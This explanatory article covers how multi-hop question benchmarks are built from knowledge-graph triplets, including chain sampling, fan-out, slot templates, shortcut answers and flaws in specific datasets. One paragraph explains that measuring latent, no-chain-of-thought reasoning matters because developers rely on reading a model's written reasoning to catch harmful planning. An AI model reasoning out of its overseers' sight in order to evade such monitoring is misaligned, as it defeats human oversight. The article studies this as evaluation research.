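# Multi-hop questions built from knowledge-graph triplets: construction, slot templates and shortcut answers

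## What a multi-hop question from a knowledge graph is

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on two or more connected facts. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, because Johansson was born in 1984 and the United States hosted the Summer Games that year. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models can combine facts as well as recall them one at a time. A useful test needs hundreds or thousands of questions, which is a lot to write by hand, so many builders use a program that picks connected facts from a database and inserts the names into ready-made sentences.

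### Triplets, relations and chains

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, for example (Scarlett Johansson, year of birth, 1984). The subjects and objects are the graph's entities, and each relation is a labelled link from one entity to another, so triplets that share an entity form a network. DBpedia and Freebase, two early general-purpose graphs, both date from 2007, and Google made the term "knowledge graph" popular in 2012 with a product called the Knowledge Graph. Wikidata is the most important graph for multi-hop questions. Volunteers edit it, and it has links to the matching Wikipedia articles. SPARQL is the standard language for querying such graphs. A query is a set of triplets with some places left blank, and the result is the entities that fill the blanks.

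A hop is one step along one relation, from an entity to the next. A chain is a sequence of triplets in which the object of each is the subject of the one after it. The Johansson question rests on a chain of two:

- (Scarlett Johansson, year of birth, 1984)
- (1984, host country of the Summer Olympics, United States)

The chain starts with Johansson, the head entity (e1), who is named in the question. The year 1984 is the bridge entity (e2). It is not in the question, and the answerer has to identify it to reach the answer. The United States is the answer entity (e3).

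The second triplet is simpler than what a real graph holds. Wikidata has an entry for the 1984 Summer Olympics, with the date and the country as separate facts about it, so a strict count would give more than two links. The number of hops in a question therefore depends partly on what its builder treats as a single relation.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write relations as functions, and the notation is handy. If r1 is "year of birth" and r2 is "host country of the Summer Olympics", then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3. Putting the first into the second gives

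r2(r1(e1)) = e3

which is the whole two-hop question in one line. Longer chains work the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, define a question with k hops as k functions applied in turn, with k − 1 bridge entities between the head and the answer.

A function returns exactly one value, so not every relation is a function. "Year of birth" is one, but "person born in the year" is not, because millions of people were born in 1984, and "host country of the Summer Olympics" has no value for 1983. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only triplets whose object is either the single one for that subject and relation or the best known. Keeping the best-known object is a compromise, because the question may then have other true answers that the builder has decided not to count.

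To put the question into words, the builder writes the inner part, r1(e1), as a descriptive mention, a phrase that identifies the bridge entity without naming it. For example, the builder writes "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" where the year itself would otherwise go.

Some combinations of two relations have their own name. The father of someone's mother is their maternal grandfather, so "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" reads like a request for one fact although it rests on two triplets. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) call these inference questions. They call a question compositional when no single term covers both steps, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 7,478 inference questions and 86,979 compositional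 ones.

Chain questions are the main subject here, but graphs also yield other types. A comparison question compares two entities ("Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?"). An intersection question asks which entities meet several conditions, and a counting question asks how many do. Builders also combine types, for instance by asking which of two films has the older director.

### Four situations in which people ask these questions

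The same question tests different abilities depending on what the model has in front of it.

**With the graph supplied**, the system can look up triplets, but it must work out which relations the question refers to and follow them. For the Johansson question, it has to find her entry, pick out her birth date from dozens of other facts, and use that date to find the Games. The most common benchmarks of this kind are WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. Both have serious flaws, according to *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), a manual check of more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 datasets. Only 49.33% of the sampled ComplexWebQuestions items were judged correct.

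**With text supplied**, the model has to find the chain in a set of paragraphs. Ho and colleagues pair each question with ten paragraphs. For a two-hop chain, one describes the head entity, one describes the bridge entity, and the other eight are distractors on similar topics. The question and answer key come from the graph, but the model sees only text. *Self-Critique Guided Iterative Reasoning for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) uses 2WikiMultiHopQA alongside two other text benchmarks, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and rates MuSiQue the hardest, with chains of up to four hops.

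In the **closed-book** setting, the model gets only the question, so both facts have to come from what it learned in training. If the model may write before it answers, it can write that Johansson was born in 1984 and then work out who hosted the Games that year. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, and it turns one two-hop question into two one-hop questions, with the bridge entity written out. If the model has to answer immediately, any joining of the facts must happen through latent reasoning, inside the network, in the computation that produces the first words of the reply.

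Latent answering is much harder, though the best models have improved at it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and allowed no written reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores were obtained with filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, the two-hop score was 46%. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also can't be turned off, so Greenblatt had to start its reply for it and mark any response that included reasoning as wrong.

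The contrast between latent and written answers also arises when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks for a birth year that requires both kinds of fact. Guessing scores 33.3%. Most of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training text, stayed close to that. Only the largest standard Transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that gain. These models are small by current standards, so the result is compatible with Greenblatt's, but it shows that having the facts in the prompt is not enough for a model to combine them without writing out the steps.

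**With a search tool**, a model can run any number of web searches. This makes a two-hop question about famous entities very easy, since one search finds Johansson's birth year and another finds the host of the 1984 Games. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) build chains of five to nine steps and still find the questions too easy when the clues are stated plainly, because a direct search turns up the answer. They therefore use a language model to blur the clues, for example by replacing an exact date with a range.

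### Why builders use graphs, and what they use the scores for

The first advantage of building questions from a knowledge graph is that the program records the intermediate answers, which a person writing a hard question may never do. If the program went from Johansson to 1984 to the United States, a tester can ask about each step separately. Ho and colleagues store the triplets with every question and ask models to produce them as well as the answer.

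Building questions from a knowledge graph also makes larger datasets possible. R4C, an earlier dataset in which people wrote out the reasoning behind each answer, has 4,588 questions, while 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was made with templates, has 192,606. Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts from 52 combinations of relations, and *OffSeeker* (2026) describes 66,000 search questions that a language model wrote from a graph of linked entities.

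Builders can also set the number of hops by choosing how many edges of the graph to follow, so they can compare two-hop and four-hop questions drawn from the same source of facts. Lu and colleagues list this among their reasons for using graphs, along with the fact that anyone can trace an answer back to a triplet. A traceable answer can still be wrong, however, as the error rate in ComplexWebQuestions suggests. A wrong or outdated triplet leads to a wrong answer key, which a program can generate as quickly as a correct one.

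Researchers use the scores as evidence for several claims, including that knowing facts and combining them are separate abilities. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work in which models fail two-hop questions even though they can answer both of the single-hop questions inside them. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of two to four hops, and also asked it for the single facts. When the model knew all the single facts in a question, it got 609 two-hop questions right and 420 wrong (59% correct), and 275 four-hop questions right and 397 wrong (41% correct). The share of correct answers among questions whose single facts the model knows is its composability.

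If a model answers the Johansson question by looking up her birth year internally and then using it, correcting a wrong birth year in the model should also correct its answer about the Olympics. If the model has instead memorised the combined fact separately, the correction will not carry over. Yang and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying latent hops, because editing simple facts will never be enough if models recall complex facts whole.

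The most consequential claim concerns how much a model can work out without writing it down. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something harmful, but this helps only if the planning has to appear there. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured 14 models on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. The strongest, GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. They acknowledge that the figure is an imperfect measure of reasoning, since the benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and much else, and some questions test recall. Chained questions test the same ability more narrowly, with the advantage that the builder knows exactly which intermediate steps the model would have had to work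 out.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses two-hop questions for this purpose and shows how much the result can depend on the facts chosen. After further training on invented facts, models failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Shortcuts

All these claims depend on the model having reached the right answer through the chain. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without using every hop of the intended chain. The Johansson question has one, since she is American and a model that named her own country would be right.

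A correct final answer doesn't show that a model followed both hops. The intended route computes r2(r1(e1)), but an ordinary score checks only whether the output equals e3. A model could also reach e3 another way, for example through a memorised link between the names of e1 and e3, or by always giving the most common answer. To tell these routes apart, a builder needs evidence beyond the answer, or questions on which the other routes fail. Greenblatt tried the second approach, choosing question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score below 5%.

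The wording of a question sometimes creates a shortcut. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" nominally has two hops. But writers introduce presidents by number so often that "17th US president" is almost a second name for Andrew Johnson, and a model that reads it that way only has to recall one fact. Greenblatt tried to exclude such phrases. When a model has text or a search tool, a single paragraph or web page may give the answer outright, so the model doesn't have to identify the bridge entity.

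Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model still answered some of the multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed its knowledge of the first hop. They also tried to read entities out of a model's internal state, layer by layer, on questions it had answered correctly. If the model worked hop by hop, the bridge entities should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, at the name of the head entity. This does not show that the model skipped the chain, because they saw no such reversal on two-hop questions, and an entity that a researcher can read out is not necessarily one that the model uses.

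Yang and colleagues found mixed evidence that models follow the chain. They changed prompts so that a phrase did or did not describe the bridge entity, and checked whether the model's internal recall of that entity was stronger when it did. They then checked whether stronger recall brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names the bridge entity directly. Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance, but in more than 80% for some combinations of relations. A model may well follow the chain for one type of question and answer another type differently, and a single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark combines the two.

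Shortcuts matter when a score is used as evidence of composition or hidden reasoning, because each question that a model can answer by a shortcut inflates the score. They don't matter to someone who only wants a system that gives correct answers.

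## Choosing a graph and sampling chains of facts

A program takes the answer key straight from the graph, so the builder must first decide which graph to trust. Freebase, Wikidata and YAGO cover general knowledge. Other graphs cover a single field such as medicine, and some builders have a language model extract a new graph from documents. The graphs differ in the age of their facts, whether a snapshot (a frozen, dated copy) exists, and their typical problems.

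| Graph | Age of the facts | Snapshot | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 2015 or earlier | The final release | Outdated facts that nobody corrects |
| Wikidata | Changes daily | Dated copies, if the builder keeps one | Tangled categories, redundant facts, missing values |
| YAGO 4.5 | Fixed at release | Each numbered version | Factual errors carried over from Wikidata |
| Single-field graphs | Date of the databases behind them | Usually each release | Relations with long lists of values |
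| Graphs extracted from documents | Date of the documents | Only if the builder publishes one | Misread sentences, two things under one name |

### Where the facts come from

WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and several other well-known benchmarks use Freebase, which closed in 2015. Because the graph no longer changes, anyone can rerun a query and get the same answer. But a model that correctly names today's office-holder can be marked wrong if the answer key dates from 2015.

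Wikidata is more current but less tidy. Dammu, Naidu and Shah (2025) chose YAGO 4.5 for *Dynamic-KGQA* because Wikidata's many volunteer editors have left it with a convoluted structure, redundant entries and loops in its categories. They had in mind systems that explore a graph step by step and call a model at every step. Loops matter less to a builder who follows only a few hand-picked relations.

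Graphs that cover a single field often have relations with many values. PrimeKG, for example, links drugs, diseases and proteins. One drug can treat several diseases and one disease can involve many proteins, so a chain from drug to disease to protein usually ends in a list of proteins. A different problem in finance is that company facts change every year. *FinReflectKG* addresses this with a graph that dates each triplet and links it to a passage in the 2022–2024 filings of S&P 100 companies.

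Builders extract graphs from documents mainly to get facts that a model is unlikely to have memorised. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recent research papers for this reason. The weakness is that nobody has checked whether the extracted facts are true. *Omne-R1* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which extracts graphs in 20 subject areas, warns that each answer is correct only within its own graph. That is acceptable when the model can search the graph, but it makes the questions unsuitable for closed-book tests.

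### Three ways to sample a chain

The simplest method is a random walk. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, used one to build MegaWikiQA from Wikidata5M, an extract of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 22 million triplets. Their example has three hops:

1. The program takes a seed triplet, (Marie Curie, country of citizenship, France).
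2. It lists the triplets that have France as their subject and picks one, with equal probability for each. Here it picks (France, head of government, François Bayrou).
3. It does the same from Bayrou and gets (François Bayrou, place of birth, Bordères).

The question then asks where the head of government of Marie Curie's country was born. The program uses every triplet in the graph as a seed several times and writes the questions without a language model. It produced about 10 million questions for each length from one to four hops.

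A walk can move from one topic to another, as this one does. Dammu and colleagues keep to a topic by starting from a short text, such as a passage about Harry Potter. Their program finds the entities in the text that are also in the graph, collects every triplet that contains one of them, and looks for the smallest set of triplets that connects all the entities. A language model writes questions from this set and lists the triplets that support each answer. The program rejects a question if any of the listed triplets is not in the set.

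The builder can also choose the relations first and look for entities afterwards. Suppose the builder wants to ask where the founders of companies studied. "Founded by" leads to a person and "educated at" starts from one, so the two relations fit together. The query is:

- (?company, founded by, ?person)
- (?person, educated at, ?university)

The builder then draws as many matches as needed. This makes it easy to have the same number of questions for each pair of relations and to score each pair separately, which is useful because Yang and colleagues found that a model may follow the chain for one pair and not for another. *FinReflectKG* selects patterns by counting which sequences of two or three relations occur often across industries. A frequent pattern supplies plenty of examples, but it may be frequent only because company filings repeat the same kinds of statement.

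Finally, a builder can extend a question that a real person asked. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, made ComplexWebQuestions this way. They started from WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), which has 4,737 questions, each with a SPARQL query that finds the answer in Freebase. Those questions came from an older set, WebQuestions, whose builders collected them from Google's search suggestions. People mostly type simple questions into a search engine, and *A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020) puts the share of simple questions in WebQuestions at 84%.

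To add a hop, Talmor and Berant's program replaces an entity in the query with a blank and adds a triplet that only this entity can complete. For example, a question about where the River Shannon ends becomes "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" The answer stays the same because the new hop goes at the start of the chain.

About 45% of ComplexWebQuestions consists of these compositions. Another 45% are conjunctions, where the program adds a condition that removes some of the original answers. For example, a question about Robert Pattinson's films becomes "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" The rest are superlatives and comparatives, such as which of someone's schools was founded most recently. A score on the whole dataset therefore measures how well a system narrows lists at least as much as how well it follows chains.

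The program used 687 hand-made templates to word its additions, and 200 crowd workers rewrote the results as 34,689 questions in natural English, at an average cost of 11 cents each. Talmor and Berant admit that the mix of questions is artificial. One question about what to see in Vienna became "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?"

### Fan-out

Fan-out occurs when a relation has several values, so the chain splits, and it can split again at the next hop. In an example from Talmor and Berant, a search for the author of "Without End" returns two writers, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski, so the author's birthplace could be Cardiff or Lviv. Their full question also requires that the city hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament, which leaves only Lviv.

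Fan-out removes a large share of possible chains. Suppose that 60% of the companies in a graph have exactly one founder and that 70% of founders attended exactly one university. If the two are independent, the share of companies that lead to a single university is

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

or 42%. If a third relation has a single value 80% of the time, the share falls to 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about 34%.

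A random walk that starts from triplets produces even fewer chains with a single answer. If 60 of 100 companies have one founder and 40 have two, there are 140 founder triplets, and only 60 of those (43%) belong to companies with one founder. After the university hop, the share of chains with a single answer is 30% instead of 42%.

Independence is only an approximation. Famous companies probably have more founders on record, and those founders more universities. If so, companies with one recorded founder are more likely to have a founder with one recorded university, and more than 42% of companies pass. Two founders may also have attended the same university, in which case the question has one answer even though the chain splits.

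Dhankhar and colleagues avoid fan-out by keeping only relations that are one-to-one or many-to-one, such as "place of birth", where many people share a town but each person has one birthplace. This filter is easy to apply, but dropping whole relations also discards unambiguous facts, such as the founder of a company that has only one. It also depends on classifying the relations correctly. They kept "country of citizenship", but Marie Curie was born in Warsaw as a subject of the Russian Empire and became French by marriage, so even the example above has more than one possible starting point.

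The alternative is to check each subject separately and keep the companies with only one founder in the graph. This leaves more chains, but it relies on the graph being complete. If Wikidata's volunteers entered only one of a company's three founders, the company passes the filter, and a model that names another founder's university is marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Other filters

Facts about births, deaths and authorship are safer to use than facts about offices, populations and company ownership, which change over time. The MegaWikiQA example was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026, because François Bayrou had left office in September 2025. A builder who needs changeable facts can put a date in the question and keep the graph snapshot that the answer came from.

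**Repeated entities.** A walk can go from Germany to its capital, Berlin, and from Berlin back to its country, Germany. The question would then contain its own answer. A rule against visiting an entity twice prevents this. It also helps to check for a direct triplet from the head entity to the answer, which would make the bridge entity unnecessary.

A **hub** is an entity with very many links, such as the United States or hydrogen. Hubs make poor bridges because a description like "a compound that contains hydrogen" fits millions of things. Walks through the graph also reach them often. To limit the problem, Liu, Ji and colleagues accept a starting entity only if the part of the graph within three hops of it has roughly 20 to 400 entities. The lower limit ensures enough paths to choose from, and the upper limit excludes the most crowded neighbourhoods.

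**Implausible pairs of relations.** Few people would ask for the birthplace of the head of government of someone's country. A model may fail such a question because the phrase is hard to untangle, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it can combine the facts. Choosing relation pairs by hand or asking a language model to pick a sensible path solves this. However, some web page may already answer a plausible question, so a model is more likely to have memorised the combined fact.

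### How sampling skews the questions

Even if every chain passes the filters, the sampling method affects which entities appear most often. If a program uses each triplet once as a seed, the number of chains whose first hop leads to an entity equals the number of triplets that point to it. For example, if a graph has 600 American, 300 French and 100 Icelandic people, and the program walks from each person to their country and then to its capital, 60% of the answers are Washington, D.C. A model that always gives that answer scores 60% without using the name in the question.

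The filter for single values can make this worse because it keeps many-to-one relations, in which many subjects share an object. These often lead to a short list of countries, languages or professions. Common relations also crowd out rare ones, because a relation with a million triplets provides a thousand times as many seeds as one with a thousand.

Drawing the same number of questions for each pair of relations corrects the second problem but not the first. To correct the first, the builder has to limit how many questions share an answer or a bridge entity. In the example, keeping 100 people from each country would lower the score for always answering "Washington" to 33%, and adding more countries would lower it further. The limit removes questions (700 of the 1,000 here), but a large graph usually has more than enough.

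Well-connected entities also tend to be well known, so models are more likely to know the facts about them. A high score on questions from a random walk may not carry over to obscure entities. Subjects that are better connected in the source also tend to yield more questions. Liu, Ji and colleagues ended up with 6,573 questions on history and only 1,286 on law, and they attribute such differences to how well connected each graph was.

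### Benchmarks built from scientific papers

*AutoQG* (Hu, 2026) extracted 243,000 triplets from over 4,000 scientific papers, or about 60 per paper. One language-model agent extracts the triplets following an ontology, a fixed scheme of entity and relation types. A second checks them for accuracy and consistency over repeated rounds of refinement. A third writes the questions and attaches the chain of triplets and the supporting text to each. Readers can trace each of the more than 20,000 resulting questions back to a passage, so they can catch places where an agent misread the paper, but not errors in the paper itself.

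Hu also released a subset of about 7,000 questions that strong models struggle with. Questions with wrong answer keys may be more common in this subset than in the full set, because they are difficult for every model.

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) built ChemKGMultiHopQA, which they now call ChemComp in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from the introductions of papers on ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint site. They used one model to find chemical names and another, GPT-4o, to check the names and extract relations. They then sampled paths of one to four hops, requiring each link to come from a different source text so that no single passage supports the whole chain. A language model wrote a question for each link, joined the questions, and checked both the parts and the result.

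The graph is sparse, with 14,523 entities and 13,419 links split across 4,684 separate pieces. The largest piece holds 7,318 entities and the others average fewer than two, so almost all the longer chains must come from the largest one. The average entity has 1.85 links, while hydrogen has 257 and carbon has 250.

Chemists accepted only 5% of the questions at first. After three rounds of feedback and changes to the pipeline, they reviewed a random sample of 120 questions and accepted 90%. They rated the other 12 as poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid. Given the sample size, the true share of poor questions could be from about 6% to 17%.

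The questions probably have multiple answers because the program gives the object of a relation and asks for the subject. In an example from the instructions to the language model, the fact that methane oxidises to form carbon dioxide becomes a question about what oxidises to form carbon dioxide. The expected answer is "methane", but ethanol and many other compounds would also be correct.

One of the published four-hop chains has other faults. It runs from "solution" to graphene, to membranes, to nitrogen, and then to a porous material that takes up oxygen much more readily than nitrogen. The chain still includes "solution", although the instructions for checking names list it as a generic word to remove. "Membranes" refers to two different things: graphene membranes that protect against radiation damage in one source, and membranes that capture carbon dioxide from air in another. The question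 also calls nitrogen "the major atmospheric diatomic gas", which identifies it without the earlier hops.

Of the 971 questions in the first version of the dataset, 96 (9.9%) had at least one shortcut edge, a direct link that bypasses part of the chain. Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) removed every question that all the tested models got wrong, to reduce ambiguity. This probably removed many faulty questions, but it would also remove valid ones that were too hard for those models, which makes the benchmark easier. The 2026 version has 1,188 questions.

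*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 of these questions. The models averaged 37% correct from memory, 69% when given the right passages, and 81% when they could search several times and reason between searches. With repeated searches, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 88%. If about 10% of the questions are faulty, as the chemists' review suggests, a score of 88% leaves little room to tell better models apart.

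## Turning a chain into a question with slot templates

A slot template is a sentence with a gap for a name. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used such sentences to test which facts a language model had learned from its training text. They wrote one sentence for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", filled the first slot, and had the model fill the second, as in "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA, covers only single facts with one-word answers. Because each relation has only one wording, a wrong answer may mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, or only that it handles that phrasing poorly.

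To ask about a chain of facts, builders use the same kind of template but fill the slot with a phrase instead of a name.

### Nesting one template in another

Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Theseus in the Graph*, give a three-hop chain that starts from the fashion house Miu Miu:

- (Miu Miu, founded by, Miuccia Prada)
- (Miuccia Prada, educated at, University of Milan)
- (University of Milan, headquarters location, Milan)

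The builder writes two templates for each relation so that they can be nested. One is a question for when the relation is the last hop, and the other is a phrase for when another hop follows.

| Relation | Question | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| founded by | Who founded [X]? | the founder of [X] |
| educated at | Where did [X] study? | the university that [X] attended |
| headquarters location | Where is the headquarters of [X]? | the city where [X] has its headquarters |

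For one hop, the program puts the name straight into a question: "Who founded Miu Miu?" The answer is Miuccia Prada.

To build a two-hop question, the method puts the name "Miu Miu" into a phrase, "the founder of Miu Miu", and then puts that phrase into the next relation's question, "Where did the founder of Miu Miu study?" The answer is the University of Milan.

For three hops, it puts "the founder of Miu Miu" into "the university that [X] attended", then puts the resulting phrase into the last question. This gives "Where is the headquarters of the university that the founder of Miu Miu attended?", and the answer is Milan.

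If p1 is the phrase template for the first relation, p2 for the second, and q3 the question template for the third, then the three-hop question is

q3(p2(p1(e1)))

This has the same structure as the functions r3(r2(r1(e1))) that produce the answer, so a program can write the question and look up the answer in one pass. The slot can also hold a number, as in Greenblatt's questions about atomic numbers.

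Short templates can produce ambiguous questions. "Milan" reasonably answers "Where did the founder of Miu Miu study?", but the answer key lists the university. One of Hernandez and colleagues' templates produces "At which educational institution did the founder of Miu Miu receive their education?" This is clumsier but allows only one kind of answer. The three-hop question has a different problem that no template can fix, which is that the name "University of Milan" contains the answer.

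### Templates for relations and templates for whole chains

Suppose a builder has 20 relations and wants four wordings of each question. One-hop questions take 80 templates. Adding one phrase for each relation brings the total to 100, which is enough for chains of any length. Writing a separate template for every chain would take 1,600 templates for two-hop questions (20 × 20 ordered pairs of relations, with four wordings each) and another 32,000 for three-hop questions. The real figures are lower because many pairs of relations don't fit together (a city can't have a place of study, for example), but the number still grows with every hop.

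Writing templates for whole chains has the advantage that a person has read each combination. With nesting, nobody may have checked how "the university that [X] attended" reads inside "Where is the headquarters of [X]?", and small awkward phrasings add up as the chain gets longer. Four benchmarks show the range of solutions.

Dhankhar and colleagues use pure nesting for MegaWikiQA. A recursive function turns each chain into a noun phrase. If the last relation is "place of birth", the function writes "the place of birth of" and then calls itself on the rest of the chain, until only the head entity's name is left. The program then adds "What is" and a question mark, so the Marie Curie chain becomes "What is the place of birth of the head of government of the country ..." Dhankhar and colleagues wrote over 400 candidate question templates, tried them out on a sample of triplets, and assigned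 the most suitable one to each of the 822 relations, so the same chain always gives the same question.

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025) also nest templates in *ReasonVQA*, but for questions about photographs. The innermost slot holds the type of object in the picture, so "Who designed [X]?" becomes "Who designed this skyscraper?" They use 182 main templates, one for each relation, and 100 sub-clause templates, which serve the same purpose as the phrases above. A relation such as height needs no sub-clause template, because its value is a number and the chain can't continue from there. They write templates only when a relation first appears, so they need fewer new ones as the dataset grows. The 282 templates yield about 4.2 million image-question pairs, but only 123,204 questions with distinct text.

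The questions have at most three hops because longer chains led to more grammatical errors. Twenty people rated 1,000 randomly chosen questions, judging 84% natural or very natural, 2.5% ungrammatical, and 96% of the answers correct. These are good results for a program, but they mostly concern short questions. Three-hop questions make up 0.13% of the full dataset, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two.

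Hernandez and colleagues write templates for whole chains in their benchmark, MQUAKE-ST, a version of MQuAKE with a fixed graph. They replaced the original questions partly because some left out information needed to identify the chain. Each relation or chain of relations now has at least three templates. GPT-5.4 polished the wording and suggested variants, and people then checked every template. Using a language model at this stage is sensible because people can catch a mistake in a template before it appears in hundreds of questions.

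In *LC-QuAD 2.0* (2019), Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues leave the final wording to crowd workers, as Talmor and Berant did. They begin with 22 query templates, which are patterns of triplets. A program fills a pattern from the graph and turns it into a rough, often ungrammatical question. One group of workers rewrites the question in proper English, and another paraphrases the result with synonyms and a different sentence structure. A third group judges whether the two versions mean the same, answering "yes", "no" or "can't say". The dataset has 30,000 questions, each with a paraphrase, and covers 21,258 entities and 1,310 relations.

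| Benchmark | What gets a template | Stock of templates | Questions | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaWikiQA | Each relation | Over 400 candidates, matched to 822 relations | About 10 million per length | 4 hops |
| ReasonVQA | Each relation | 182 main, 100 sub-clause | 4.2 million | 3 hops |
| MQUAKE-ST | Each chain of relations | At least 3 per chain | 29,081 with one answer, 21,979 with several allowed | 4 hops |
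| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Each query pattern | 22 | 30,000 | 2 connected facts |

### Why one wording is not enough

A system trained on questions with a single wording may learn the wording instead of the task. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues trained six question-answering systems on one version of each question and evaluated them on rephrased versions.

They used MQUAKE-ST and a much smaller dataset, KINSHIP, about two families with 24 members in total. Every KINSHIP training question has the same form, for example "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?" The rephrased questions include possessives, such as "Who is Penelope's husband's son's nephew?" On KINSHIP, five of the six systems lost more than half their accuracy. One of them, MINERVA, which learns to walk through a graph step by step, fell from 94% to 20% on KINSHIP but only from 88% to 86% on MQUAKE-ST.

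The likely reason is that the MQUAKE-ST program picks a wording at random for each chain, so most of the variants had already appeared in the training data. KINSHIP's small size (780 questions) may also contribute. All six systems are far worse at parsing text than a current language model, which would have no trouble with a possessive. The result matters mainly for benchmarks that come with a training set, especially if the training and test sets share templates. Dhankhar and colleagues guard against this problem by having GPT-4.1 rephrase 10,000 test questions.

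The possessive form also puts Penelope first, followed by the relations in hop order, while the "of" form lists the relations in reverse and ends with Penelope. This could matter in tests of latent reasoning, because a model that reads from left to right can't start the first hop of an "of" question until it reaches the final word. A builder who compares two sets of questions should therefore use the same order in both.

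### 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues combined several kinds of template in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The dataset has 57,989 comparison questions and 40,160 bridge-comparison questions, as well as compositional and inference questions.

The compositional questions use 13 relations for the first hop, such as "director" and "founded by", and 22 for the second, such as "place of birth" and "educated at". There are 799 handwritten templates for these combinations, and the head entity belongs to one of 15 types, including films, songs and newspapers.

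The templates for comparison questions are based on the 17,456 human-written comparison questions in HotpotQA's training data. Software replaced the names in those questions with labels, leaving patterns that could be turned into templates. Any that would let a reader answer from one paragraph were left out. A bridge-comparison question adds a hop on each side of the comparison, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" The 62 templates for these questions are all about the directors or producers of films.

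The inference questions, such as the one about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, rest on logical rules. The rule behind that question is

mother(a, b) and father(b, c) ⇒ maternal grandfather(a, c)

Ho and colleagues started with rules from AMIE, a program that finds such regularities in a graph, and checked them by hand. They had 50 candidate relations and kept 28 rules. For example, they dropped a rule that infers someone's nationality from the country of their birthplace, because a paragraph about a person usually states their nationality.

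Some of the 28 rules are not always true. The mother of a man's child need not be his wife, and a doctoral adviser's employer need not be where the student studied. In doubtful cases, a question was used only if Wikidata confirmed the inferred fact. This keeps the answer correct, but it also means the graph contains a direct triplet from the head entity to the answer. About half of the rules lead to a relation that Wikidata stores directly, such as mother, sibling or employer. Such a question can still take two hops when the paragraphs are supplied, but in a closed-book test it may take only one.

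To create a compositional or inference question, the program picks a head entity, follows a permitted relation to a bridge entity, and follows another to the answer. It then fetches the Wikipedia summaries of the head and bridge entities. The head entity's summary must mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the bridge entity's summary must mention the answer. The program discards the chain if the first relation has a second value in Wikidata. It fills a template once the chain passes these checks.

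The check on the summaries only searches for the name, which causes errors. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the spouse of Rakel Dink. Her Wikipedia summary contains his name only because she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation, so a reader can't learn from it that they were married. Ho and colleagues removed many such cases, but when they checked 100 random training questions, they still found eight where the text didn't support the triplet.

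When asked for the triplets behind each answer, the baseline system got the whole set right for about 1% of test questions. People did much better, but even the best of three workers on each question matched the answer key exactly in only 64% of cases. Ho and colleagues attribute this mainly to names, because a person can have several and the key accepts only one. A low triplet score is therefore weak evidence that a system reasoned badly.

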